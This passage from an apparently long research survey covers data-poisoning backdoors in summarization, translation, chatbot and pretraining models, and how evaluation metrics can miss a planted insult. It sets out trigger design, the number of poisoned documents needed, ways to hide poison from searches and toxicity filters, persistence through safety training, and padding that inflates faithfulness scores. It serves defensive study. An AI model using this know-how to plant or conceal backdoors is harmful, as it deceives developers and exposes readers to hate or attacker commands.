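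The filtering mattered more in a larger training set of five million translated pairs and five million English sentences. The simple version succeeded only 0.7% of the time there with 1,024 poisoned sentences, about 0.02% of the English-only text. The filtered version succeeded 43% of the time, even when the researchers gave the clean pairs eight times their normal weight as a defense. The attack did not visibly reduce general translation quality. On BLEU, which compares a translation with a human reference much as ROUGE does for summaries, the poisoned system scored 33.5 and the clean one 33.1.

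This attack is closer than model spinning to what a real data poisoner would do. The attacker contributes about a thousand sentences, doesn't interfere with the training, and can filter the sentences with a public translation service, so access to the victim's system isn't needed. The translator also applies the insult to the intended target, because the training sentences put it directly beside the name. However, the planted text is only a word or a short phrase, and "dopey" is mild. The study doesn't show that a translator would learn to compose a new hateful sentence.

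The poisoned sentences in this attack contain the name, so a developer who noticed the insults could search the training data for it. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, had already shown how to evade such a search. They wrote complaints about the "Apple iPhone" and replaced the product's name with other words, such as "Microsoft iPad", that they calculated would have a similar effect on the trained model. They then fine-tuned a language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments with 150 of these sentences added. When they prompted it with "Apple iPhone", nearly 20% of its continuations were negative, although none of the poisoned examples contained the phrase. Negative remarks about a phone are much milder than hate speech, but the same concealment could make a toxic backdoor hard to trace.

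### Measuring success and stealth

These studies each measured success differently, which makes them hard to compare. Jiang, Kadhe and colleagues (2023), in *Forcing Generative Models to Degenerate Ones*, proposed a common measure that they call Target Match. The attacker's chosen output contains a set of distinctive phrases, and the measure counts how many of them the model reproduces:

Target Match = average over test inputs of (target phrases in the output ÷ all target phrases)

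A high value on inputs with the trigger means that the attack succeeded, and a low value on inputs without it means that the attack is stealthy. The researchers also checked performance on clean inputs, using ROUGE for summarization and perplexity for text completion. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text, and lower is better.

Their triggers were sentences about the planet Mars, and the planted output was a medical passage with twelve rare terms. They fine-tuned T5-Small to summarize and GPT-2 to continue a text. The table gives Target Match for inputs that began with the trigger, after fine-tuning that updated all the model's parameters.

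| Task and data | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, US congressional bills | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Summarization, XSum | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Completion, Wikipedia articles | 0.1% | 3.6% | 44.6% |
| Completion, Enron emails | 0% | 21.4% | 78.5% |

Without the trigger, Target Match stayed below 1% in all of these tests. Poisoning 1% of the examples gave near-total control over the summarizers, while similar control over the completion models took at least 5%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that completion is harder to attack, but the comparison is confounded because the two tasks used different models and the completion datasets were smaller. A 1% rate meant about 93 poisoned examples for Wikipedia, compared with 567 for XSum.

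The position of the trigger also mattered. When the Mars sentences appeared at a random point in a congressional bill, Target Match was 4% at a poisoning rate of 1%, and it leveled off at about two thirds at higher rates. The researchers don't explain why it leveled off. The model may read only the first part of a long bill, in which case it would never receive triggers near the end.

The clean ROUGE scores were less favorable to an attacker. On the congressional bills, ROUGE-1 fell from 0.546 to 0.537 at 1% poisoning. On XSum it fell from 0.326 to 0.298, which a careful developer might notice. But the XSum drop was almost as large at 1% poisoning as at 10%, so something other than the amount of poison may have caused it.

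A follow-up, *Turning Generative Models Degenerate* (Jiang, Kadhe and colleagues, 2024), explains why ROUGE is a poor way to measure an attack that adds a few words to an otherwise correct output. The poisoned and correct outputs overlap so much that a model scores well against the attacker's text even if its output lacks the addition. Target Match avoids this problem by checking only for the planted phrases. It is less useful for a hateful sentence that the model words differently each time, and useless to a defender who doesn't know the phrases.

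The follow-up also reports that single rare words, a standard trigger in attacks on text classifiers, work poorly for generation. That conclusion is too broad because it rests on experiments with prefix-tuning, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of new parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In the 2023 paper, the same one-word trigger, "cf", worked perfectly on the congressional bills when training updated every parameter and 10% of the data was poisoned. A short name can therefore serve as a trigger, as it did in the spinning and translation attacks.

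Neither paper tests hate speech. The 2024 paper mentions offensive phrases mixed into a correct output as one possible goal, but in its experiments the medical passage replaces the whole summary. A reader who got a paragraph about kidney failure instead of a news summary would know something was wrong. These experiments show that a small summarizer can learn to respond reliably to a trigger from about 190 poisoned examples, 1% of the congressional bills. An accurate summary followed by one insult is a more complicated output to learn, because most of it has to vary with the article.

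### A backdoor that leaves the summary faithful

More recent work has produced triggered summaries that remain accurate. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that changes only the length of a summary. The attacker wants to run up the victim's bill, since AI companies charge for each token a model writes. The trigger is in the user's request instead of the document. In one version, adding "Tell me seriously" to a request for a short summary produces a long one.

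The researchers fine-tuned four current open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters. They altered 2% of the training examples that asked for a brief summary. The trigger made summaries of legal cases 6.2 to 7.3 times longer and summaries of news articles 1.6 to 2.3 times longer. The same trigger phrases changed the length of a clean model's summaries by less than 7%. Without the trigger, the poisoned models' summaries were 95% to 112% as long as a clean model's.

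The longer summaries were as faithful as the short ones. Another language model rated how well the source supported each summary, on a scale of 1 to 5. For the smallest model on legal cases, summaries averaged 4.36 with the trigger "seriously" and 4.26 without it, when they were brief. The ROUGE scores of the triggered summaries were close to those of long summaries that a user had requested. A quality check would therefore not detect the problem, although a user who asked for one sentence might notice receiving a long paragraph.

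This result carries over to toxic text only in part. It shows that a backdoor in a current model can leave ordinary behavior nearly unchanged and that a faithfulness score can fail to flag a triggered summary. But an invented insult is unsupported by the source, so it should lower such a score at least a little. The length backdoor was also easy to learn. The legal dataset had 1,129 training cases, so the 2% amounted to about 23 altered examples, but half of the training data already consisted of long summaries. The model could already write them and had to learn only when to do so, whereas a model that has learned to avoid insults would have more to learn.

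In one variant, the trigger is an ordinary word, so people who have never heard of the attack would often set it off. In the clean training data, every request for a brief summary said "Tersely summarize". In 2% of these examples, the attacker changed "Tersely" to "Briefly" and supplied a long summary. The poisoned models wrote long summaries in response to "briefly" and to synonyms such as "succinctly", which had not appeared in the poisoned examples. Clean models also wrote more for these synonyms than for "tersely", but the poisoned models' summaries were much longer.

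### Which kind of attack is harder to find, and which harms more people

A backdoor with a rare trigger is very hard to find by sampling. Suppose the trigger is a name that appears in one news article in 10,000, and the model adds an insult to half of its summaries of those articles. Then one summary in 20,000 contains an insult, and a tester would have to check about 60,000 random summaries for a 95% chance of seeing one. If a model adds insults to half of all its summaries without needing a trigger, checking five gives a 97% chance of seeing one. Even if only 1% of its summaries contain an insult, checking 300 gives a 95% chance.

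Trigger-free poisoning exposes far more readers to insults if nobody stops it. In a million summaries, the model with the 1% rate would produce 10,000 insults and the backdoored one about 50. But the higher rate also brings complaints sooner. If one insult in a hundred leads a reader to complain, the first complaint would come after about 100 insults on average, which the trigger-free model would produce in 10,000 summaries and the backdoored one in two million. If the developer acted on the first complaint, the two attacks would have harmed about the same number of people. A developer who tests for toxicity before release would probably catch the trigger-free model and prevent nearly all of its harm, while the backdoored model would pass.

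The harm is also concentrated, which a count of readers doesn't measure. A backdoor triggered by a person's name may reach few people, but they are the ones reading about that person, and in the translation attack every insult is about the same target.

A common trigger exposes more readers to the toxic text but also makes the backdoor easier to find. Some of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's triggers, such as "Prime Minister", occur so often in the news that a random sample of a few hundred articles would probably include several. Finding a backdoor with such a trigger is nearly as easy as finding trigger-free poisoning. For rarer names, a tester can do better than random sampling by inserting each name on a list of likely targets into the same articles and comparing the summaries. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's proposed defense uses the same idea.

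## Tests of how much poisoned data larger models need

The summarizers in these experiments had at most 13 billion parameters, and many had fewer than one billion. The largest commercial models train on far more text, but experiments since 2023 suggest that diluting poisoned examples in more data protects a model less than one would expect, because the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Most of these later experiments planted gibberish, wrong labels or a switch of language, and hateful text may be harder to plant.

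### The 250-document result

The main evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or about 260 billion tokens for the largest. The two smaller sizes trained on that ratio, half of it or double it. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained each configuration three times.

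Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the finished model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The increase passed 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

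The same 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens in total, were enough to poison both the 600-million-parameter model and the 13-billion-parameter one, although they made up 0.0035% of the smaller model's training data and only 0.00016% of the larger model's. Reaching 0.0035% of the larger model's data would have taken about 5,400 documents. As models grow, defenders have to search more text for poisoned documents that take an attacker no more work to produce. If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest training set would hold about 155 million documents, and someone who read 10,000 at random would have less than a 2% chance of finding any of the 250.

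An attacker may not need to own a website to supply 250 documents. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, identify public discussion interfaces on other people's pages as a possible place to plant text. They also stress that how much of this text reaches a model depends on how developers crawl and clean their data, so 250 documents posted online may not all reach the training data.

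The figure of 250 is not fixed. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that, in tests with gibberish and with a switch to French, a model's sensitivity to poison depended on how far its training had progressed as well as on its size. Souly and colleagues didn't test models above 13 billion parameters, and they leave open whether more complex behaviors need more examples. An insult that follows from an article's subject is more complex than random tokens, which are about the simplest thing a model could learn to write after a trigger.

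### Fixed numbers in fine-tuning

A poisoned summarization dataset enters during fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples also seems to matter more than their proportion. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often the trigger worked. They found the same pattern when they used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model that OpenAI has long since replaced.

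Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, had already shown that a small number of poisoned examples can affect a model's behavior on other tasks. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many tasks at once, each phrased as a request. They trained models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters on about 500 examples from each of ten datasets for detecting sentiment or toxicity. They added 100 poisoned examples in which negative texts that mentioned James Bond were labeled positive, then tested the models on thirteen other tasks, including detecting hate speech and threats. When a hostile text mentioned James Bond, the poisoned model called it positive or harmless 92.8% of the time. When the 100 poisoned examples were instead correctly labeled, so that a human checker would have accepted them, the rate was still 55.6%.

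This attack makes a model overlook toxic text rather than write it. It could still help an attacker whose target screens training data or summaries with a language model, because that model would fail to flag insults that contain the trigger.

A second attack was meant to ruin the output on any task, including summarization. When the input contained the trigger, the poisoned models' answers averaged two characters. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to poison across the two attacks. In the first attack, the 3-billion-parameter model mislabeled more than twice as many texts as the 770-million-parameter one, but in the second, the largest model lost 25.0 points of accuracy while the smallest lost 36.9.

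### When clean data strengthens the poison

The experiments so far suggest that extra clean data does little to weaken a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which it creates one. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but training on a model's output can pass on its habits even when the output doesn't show them. A second copy, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. A third copy, trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones written for other users, answered 72% of ordinary questions in German if the prompt mentioned Michael, and none if it didn't.

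In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so training could link German to either of them. It mostly links German to the task, which makes up more of the prompt, and an ordinary question about something else then brings out no German. The clean lists contain the task without the German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model, here in slightly changed notation:

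L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·n))

L is the share of the planted behavior that the trigger brings out, p is the number of poisoned examples, and n is the number of clean ones. q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples match the poisoned task. a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behavior to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. If the clean examples are unrelated to the task (q = 0), L stays at 0.03 however many there are.

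The effect also appeared when the poisoned examples were obviously strange. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which Michael asked for the name of a bird and got one not used since the 19th century. Adding 20,000 examples with current bird names raised the share of answers to Michael in a 19th-century persona from 8.1% to 71.9%. In a third experiment, the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming its task criteria under a system prompt that asked it to. A model trained only on those examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt, close to the untrained model's 4.3%. The rate was 15.7% when the poisoned examples made up only 20% of a training set of the same size. Data that passes a safety screen can therefore still misalign a model when mixed with other training data.

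A summarization dataset seems likely to show this effect, since its clean pairs share the task and format of the poisoned ones, but the effect needs a trigger. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the examples, the German answers disappeared in every setting they tried. More clean pairs should therefore still weaken trigger-free poisoning, in which nothing distinguishes the poisoned documents from the clean ones. It's also unclear whether a backdoor that inserts insults would need help from clean pairs, because its training examples show the insults openly. The experiments used two small models and didn't test toxic text.

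### Whether safety training removes the poison

After pre-training, developers train a general model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. This training may overwrite behavior that poisoned pre-training data planted, but it cannot overwrite what the model learns from a poisoned summarization set if the developer fine-tunes on that set afterward.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data for models of up to 7 billion parameters, then gave the models standard safety training. Three of the four planted behaviors survived:

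- Models still wrote gibberish after a trigger, in some cases for every prompt. This survived even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.
- After another trigger, they repeated the text of their prompts, which could expose private instructions.
- Without any trigger, they leaned toward a chosen product or a false fact, such as California being larger than Texas.

The fourth behavior, obeying harmful requests after a trigger, did not measurably survive safety training. In one example, a poisoned 7-billion-parameter model given the trigger and a request for a xenophobic speech produced incoherent text. Of the four behaviors, this one is the closest to writing hate, and safety training works directly against it but teaches little about gibberish or the size of Texas. But the result may overstate the effect of safety training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had only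 limited pre-training, may not have been capable enough to learn the behavior in the first place.

Souly and colleagues write that their pre-training backdoors did not last through later training, though they don't consider their test a realistic version of that training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), however, a backdoor survived three stages of clean training. The researchers pre-trained computer-operating models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using poisoned data to train them to run an attacker's command when a certain kind of file path appeared. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts, and the smallest for 13.1%.

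The 92.7% came from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if it were a fact, while documents that demonstrated it in sample conversations reached only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues also tried a much smaller dose with a rarer trigger. In a single training run, 2,500 documents made the largest model run the command for 1.4% of prompts, again in at least one of 32 attempts. That is ten times the 250 documents that were enough for gibberish, so 250 is a poor estimate for other behaviors, at least after a model has gone through further training.

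### Experiments that planted toxic text

*A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (2023) is the closest test of toxic text at different doses. It covers chatbots that developers regularly retrain on recent conversations with users. The attacker runs automated accounts that slip abuse into their conversations with the chatbot, and the next round of training teaches the chatbot to reply like its users. The researchers used other chatbots to simulate all the conversations. They attacked a 140-million-parameter BART and a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot, each fine-tuned on 60,000 pairs of messages and replies.

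The table shows the share of the chatbots' replies that a classifier labeled toxic when the attacker generated the abuse with a chatbot trained to produce it. The last two columns come from a separate backdoor attack with a one-word trigger.

| Conversations poisoned | BART, ordinary messages | BlenderBot, ordinary messages | BART, toxic messages | BlenderBot, toxic messages | BART, trigger | BlenderBot, trigger |
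|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 9.6% | 4.6% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 2.7% | 37.8% | 24.4% | 74.8% | 6.5% |
| 30% | 22.0% | 7.6% | 60.5% | 40.1% | 89.6% | 2.2% |

At a poisoning rate of 1%, the chatbots became abusive mainly toward users who were already abusive, so a polite user would have noticed almost nothing. The trigger also had almost no effect at that rate, even though the backdoor attack put abuse into 40% of the user turns in each poisoned conversation, or about 240 toxic replies in total. By contrast, about 250 documents were enough to make a model with 13 billion parameters output gibberish. The comparison is rough, because a chat reply is much shorter than a document and the training differed, but it suggests that teaching a model to produce varied insults takes more examples than teaching it to produce random tokens.

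The attack needed less poisoned data when the insults resembled one another more closely. With these insults, the trigger worked on BlenderBot 7.4% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1%, 70.6% at 10% and 99.5% at 30%. Repeated insults are also easier for a developer to spot. The researchers suspect that BlenderBot resisted the varied insults because Meta had trained it on conversations chosen for empathy and other good traits. If so, current models may be even more resistant because they get much more training of that kind, but this experiment can't show whether they are.

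Toxic poisoned data also has to get past filters that gibberish or a false fact might not set off. A filter that removed toxic pairs before training cut the trigger's success rate on BART from 89.6% to almost zero. When the attacker replaced words with synonyms to evade such filters, the trigger worked 46.6% of the time on BART despite the filter, but only 2.8% of the time on BlenderBot.

Direct evidence that poisoned data makes a model write toxic text comes from fairly small models and mostly from high poisoning rates. The largest chatbot in these toxicity tests was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat that Cheruvu and colleagues fine-tuned, and the summarization studies report toxic output only when at least 15% of the data is poisoned. The findings that a few hundred examples are enough, that the number barely grows with model size, and that the poison can survive safety training all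 come from tests of other planted behaviors. A roughly fixed number of examples may well be enough for insults too, since training treats an insult like any other sequence of words. It is less certain that the number is near 250 or that crude abuse would survive safety training. A demeaning claim about a group, stated calmly as fact in many documents, seems more likely to last. It would resemble the false beliefs that survived in Zhang and colleagues' models, and a toxicity filter would be less likely to remove it.

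## Tests of automatic metrics on text with one bad sentence

If poisoned pairs get past a developer's filters, the developer can next catch the problem when scoring the trained model's summaries. Most automatic metrics give one number for a whole summary, and adding a hateful sentence to an accurate summary may change that number less than an ordinary difference in wording. Metrics that score each sentence separately are more likely to catch the hateful sentence, but they also raise more false alarms.

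### How ROUGE scores an added insult

ROUGE-1 counts the words that a summary shares with its reference summary. If a word occurs three times in one text and twice in the other, it counts as two shared words. Three scores follow from this count:

- precision = shared words ÷ words in the summary
- recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference
- F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the summary + words in the reference)

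Papers usually report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. ROUGE-2 applies the same formulas to pairs of neighboring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

In the jobs-report example, the original summary has 74 words, the toxic version has 70, and they share 46. By this hand count, precision is 0.66, recall is 0.62 and F1 is 0.64. (ROUGE software splits numbers and contractions in its own way, so its results would differ slightly.) Forty of the shared words are in the two sentences that GPT-2 left unchanged. The other six, including "the", "to" and "dip", are in the insult and also happen to appear in the deleted half of the original. If the summary had ended after its second sentence, F1 would have been 0.70, so the insult lowers F1 by only 0.06.

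Thota and Nilizadeh report average ROUGE-1 scores on MultiNews of 0.325 for BART-Large, 0.37 for Pegasus-Large and 0.41 for T5-Small, all trained on clean data. The toxic text scores far higher, but the comparison is unfair because GPT-2 produced that text by editing the reference itself, which inflates the overlap, whereas these models had to summarize new articles in their own wording. The same inflation also raises the score of the sentiment-reversed version, which is higher still. That version says unemployment rose and changes the blog's "bad number" to a good one, yet it shares 59 of its 80 words with the original, for an F1 of 0.77.

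A fairer test starts from a typical model summary. Suppose a summary and its reference are the same length and share 40% of their words, and the model then adds a 15-word insult to the summary.

| Length of each text | Words added | Added words that match by chance | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 0 | – | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100 words | 15 | 3 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
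| 100 words | 15 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 20 words | 0 | – | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 20 words | 15 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

Recall can't fall when a model adds words, so a developer who looks only at recall will never see a penalty for an added insult. F1 stays the same if the share of added words that match the reference is half the original F1, which here means one word in five. The insult in the jobs report matched 6 words out of 30, exactly that share, so F1 didn't change. An insult added to a complete summary would usually match a smaller share, because the accurate sentences may already have matched all the reference's common words, such as "the".

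Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wrote that attacks which insert fixed strings destroy a summarizer's accuracy when the strings are long. The effect of length explains this, because a 15-word string nearly doubles a one-sentence summary but adds only 15% to a 100-word one. Even in the short summary, one hostile adjective lowers F1 only from 0.40 to 0.39, which fits the small ROUGE losses of their spun models.

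ROUGE scores may also change little when a summary is damaged. *SNaC* (2022), a study of coherence errors in book summaries, shuffled the sentences of machine-written summaries or repeated half of them, and neither change lowered ROUGE. Shuffling can't affect ROUGE-1, which ignores word order, but repeating half the sentences added a lot of useless text. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, reports that ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L often miss factual errors that researchers plant in reference summaries.

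The results are similar for errors that models make on their own. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Abstractive Summarization with Semantic-Driven Cloze Reward* (2020) compared ROUGE scores with three types of error and found correlations ranging from −0.19 to 0.14, where 0 means no relationship. Summaries with more hallucinations tended to score slightly higher. The paper points out that human-written summaries also contain outside knowledge, so an unsupported detail can match the reference summary.

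### Scores based on word meanings and probabilities

BERTScore compares words by meaning instead of spelling. The calculation is the same as for extractiveness, except that it matches single words instead of sentences and uses the reference instead of the source:

precision = (1/m) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(sⱼ, rᵢ)

Here sⱼ is the embedding of the summary's jth word (the list of numbers that represents its meaning in context), rᵢ is the embedding of the reference's ith word, and m is the number of words in the summary. Recall exchanges the roles of the two texts, and F1 combines both scores as before. An insult lowers precision only a little because each of its words is still scored by its similarity to the closest match in the reference. Adding a 15-word insult with an average similarity of 0.75 to 100 accurate words with an average of 0.90 lowers precision from 0.90 to 0.88.

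He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, tested BERTScore and other metrics on deliberately damaged text. For summarization, they used 100 news articles, each with ten additional human-written summaries as references. They counted a metric as failing if it scored a damaged set of summaries no worse than the clean set. BERTScore's precision and F1 failed when they cut the summaries short, and its recall failed when they used text copied from the source as the summary.

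Several versions of BARTScore failed the copying test too, including the one meant to measure faithfulness. Poisoned summarizers copy more from their sources, so a developer who relied on one of these metrics might see the score rise after poisoning, even if some summaries ended in insults.

BARTScore averages the logarithm of the probability that a BART model assigns to each word of the summary. A logarithm has no lower limit, so one very improbable word can lower this average more than it could an average of scores between 0 and 1. But an insult consists mostly of ordinary words, many of them easy to predict once the sentence has begun. He and colleagues also found that scorers based on BART or T5 favored summaries written by the same kind of model. If a developer fine-tuned the scoring model on the same poisoned data as the summarizer, both models might assign the insult a high probability.

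The position of the damage can also matter. MAUVE compares a set of machine-written texts with a set written by people, using a language model's representation of each text's last token. He and colleagues replaced ten tokens with random ones in Wikipedia paragraphs of about 256 tokens. With GPT-2 as the underlying model, MAUVE fell by 1.3% when the damage was at the start, 6.5% in the middle and 99.4% at the end. With RoBERTa, it fell by at least 89.7% in every position. MAUVE would therefore be most likely to catch an insult at the end of a summary. However, these drops are a poor guide to how much an insult would lower the score, because random tokens are much stranger than a fluent sentence and the researchers damaged every text in the set.

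ROUGE and BERTScore do fall when toxicity ruins the whole summary, but a drop in ROUGE is a better sign of broken text than of toxic text. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, pushed models toward toxic language by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to their internal activations. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, both scores dropped substantially under strong steering, and at the highest strengths models could end up repeating toxic keywords. Weaker steering combined with a prompt that encouraged toxicity produced toxic summaries without a complete breakdown of the text.

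### Faithfulness scores and the effect of averaging

Faithfulness metrics don't need a reference summary. Many of them use entailment, meaning that a classifier estimates whether one text implies another. AlignScore splits the source into passages and the summary into sentences, then scores each sentence against every passage. It keeps each sentence's best score and averages the results:

AlignScore = (1/m) Σⱼ maxᵢ a(dᵢ, sⱼ)

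Here a is the classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how well passage dᵢ supports sentence sⱼ, and m is the number of sentences in the summary. Nothing in an ordinary jobs report supports the claim about minorities and women being lazy, so that sentence should score close to 0. A metric that checks only for contradictions might pass the sentence, because nothing in the report contradicts it.

Averaging then hides much of the classifier's signal. If four sentences in a summary score 0.95 and the fifth, an insult, scores 0.05, the mean is 0.77. A summary made of five slightly loose paraphrases that score 0.77 each has the same mean. The minimum sentence score distinguishes the two, since it is 0.05 for the summary with the insult and 0.77 for the other.

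Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) found in *Averaging Bias* that human judgments of faithfulness have a similar weakness. Most benchmarks for faithfulness metrics have one human label per summary, and by the usual definition a single unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. The researchers had five language models label every sentence in four benchmarks, then checked whether the human labels correlated better with the mean of each summary's sentence labels or with the minimum. The mean fit better for all five models on two benchmarks and for three of the five on the other two. With the largest model, Qwen3-32B, the correlations on one benchmark were 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum.

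The researchers also found that 2% to 40% of the summaries people had labeled faithful, depending on the benchmark, contained at least one sentence that all five models marked as unsupported. An annotator checked 78 of these sentences and confirmed 61 as unfaithful. Researchers usually rank faithfulness metrics by how well they agree with human labels, so a metric that averages can rank above a stricter one that would have caught the insult.

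Using the minimum also has a drawback, because one wrongly flagged sentence can get an accurate summary rejected. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the human annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences. Suppose a checker wrongly flags one accurate sentence in ten, independently of the others, and a developer rejects any summary with a flagged sentence. The table compares the two rules, using the sentence scores of 0.95 and 0.05 from above.

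| Sentences in the summary | Mean score if one is an insult | Lowest score if one is an insult | Entirely accurate summaries rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 27% |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 41% |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 65% |

The disagreements ran in both directions, so the real rate of false alarms may be lower. Still, both rules work worse on longer summaries, because one insult changes the mean less and the minimum rejects more good summaries. A developer could reduce the false alarms by flagging only sentences that a toxicity classifier also marks.

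### Padding that raises a faithfulness score

When a metric averages sentence scores, a model can offset an insult by adding supported sentences. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested this with flawed summaries that people had corrected. They compared how scores changed when the error was corrected with how they changed when the error was left in and random sentences from the source were added. For four of the six metrics, including AlignScore, adding sentences often raised the score at least as much as correcting the error did.

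Even adding filler without any facts, such as "the document discusses", to a summary raised most of the scores from specialized models by 0.10 to 0.15. In one example, which the researchers chose because it was striking, a one-sentence summary giving the PlayStation 4's UK release date had an AlignScore of 0.33. When they added a sentence asserting that the document supported the summary, the score rose to 0.76. Averaging the two sentences' scores can't explain the whole increase, since the mean of 0.33 and a perfect 1 is 0.67. Perhaps the classifier scored the sentences together and the assertion affected how it scored both.

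Poisoning makes models copy more, so a poisoned summarizer may add this kind of padding even if the attacker didn't plan it. A summary with two accurate paraphrases scoring 0.95 each and an insult scoring 0.05 has a mean faithfulness score of 0.65. If the model also copies seven sentences from the article, each scoring 1, the mean rises to about 0.90, which would pass most thresholds even though the insult is still there.

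Some metrics split the summary more finely. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) describes one that uses a language model to break each sentence into atomic facts, the smallest claims that can be true or false on their own. It scores each fact against the best-matching part of the source and averages the scores. An insult that makes several claims would count several times, which helps the metric detect it. However, the method also filters out facts classed as unnecessary, and it might discard an insult as opinion.

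The same paper measures where in a summary the unsupported facts are. It divides each summary into five parts of equal length and subtracts the average score of the first four from the score of the last. For the five-sentence example above, with sentences of equal length and the insult at the end, the result is 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90. This reveals the insult far more clearly than the mean of 0.77, but only when the insult is at the end. Clean models can also make more mistakes late in a long summary, so a developer would need to compare the result with a clean model's.

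The standard tests of faithfulness metrics mostly use other kinds of errors. For *BUMP* (2022), annotators edited each reference summary as little as possible to introduce a single error, such as a wrong name, action, date or place. *GO FIGURE* (2020) tests whether a metric's score falls as the number of errors rises. A metric could do well on both without weighting errors by the harm they do. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* objects that planted errors rarely resemble the ones real summarizers make. That objection matters less here, because an attacker who appends insults to training summaries plants errors much as the researchers do.

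### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly have a language model read the source and the summary and rate the result. In Ramprasad and Wallace's tests, a GPT-4o-mini judge was the most reliable of the six metrics. It consistently scored corrected summaries higher, and the filler phrases barely changed its ratings. Its main weakness was relying partly on information from its training instead of the source. When the researchers gave it sources with deliberately false content, it scored a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for accurate sources. A demeaning remark built around a real statistic that the article never mentions might therefore be rated too highly, but the jobs-report insult contains no such statistic.

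UniEval, an earlier metric of this kind, was much easier to fool. Its score is the probability that a fine-tuned T5 model answers "yes" to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a summary is coherent. He et al. replaced entire summaries with a text stating only that it was coherent, consistent and relevant. UniEval's overall score rose from 0.864 to 0.905, while ROUGE-L fell from 0.286 to 0.126. ROUGE-L fell because the replacement shared almost no words with the references, which is not true of an accurate summary with an insult at the end.

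Model judges give some errors more weight than others. Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, studied two small judges, Themis and Prometheus, that rate summaries from 1 to 5. They planted eight kinds of errors in news summaries and examined how each judge's internal layers arrived at the rating. For summaries with swapped names or reversed meanings, Themis's rating settled at 2 and Prometheus's at 1. Themis gave a 4 for wrong verb tenses and a 3 for most other errors, while Prometheus gave most of the others a 4.

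Vasava and Jiang kept only the summaries whose rating changed, so these figures don't show how often a judge catches an error. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) reports a more useful measure, the share of planted errors that leave the score unchanged. A developer could apply it by adding insults to a few hundred accurate summaries and counting how many keep their old rating.

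A judge may also describe an error and still give a good score. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) found that when models rated answers about images one at a time, their written explanations often mentioned the planted error, but the score didn't fall enough to reflect it. Reading the explanations improved detection only slightly. The study didn't test summaries, but a judge giving one overall rating could likewise deduct too little for an insult when the summary covers its source well.

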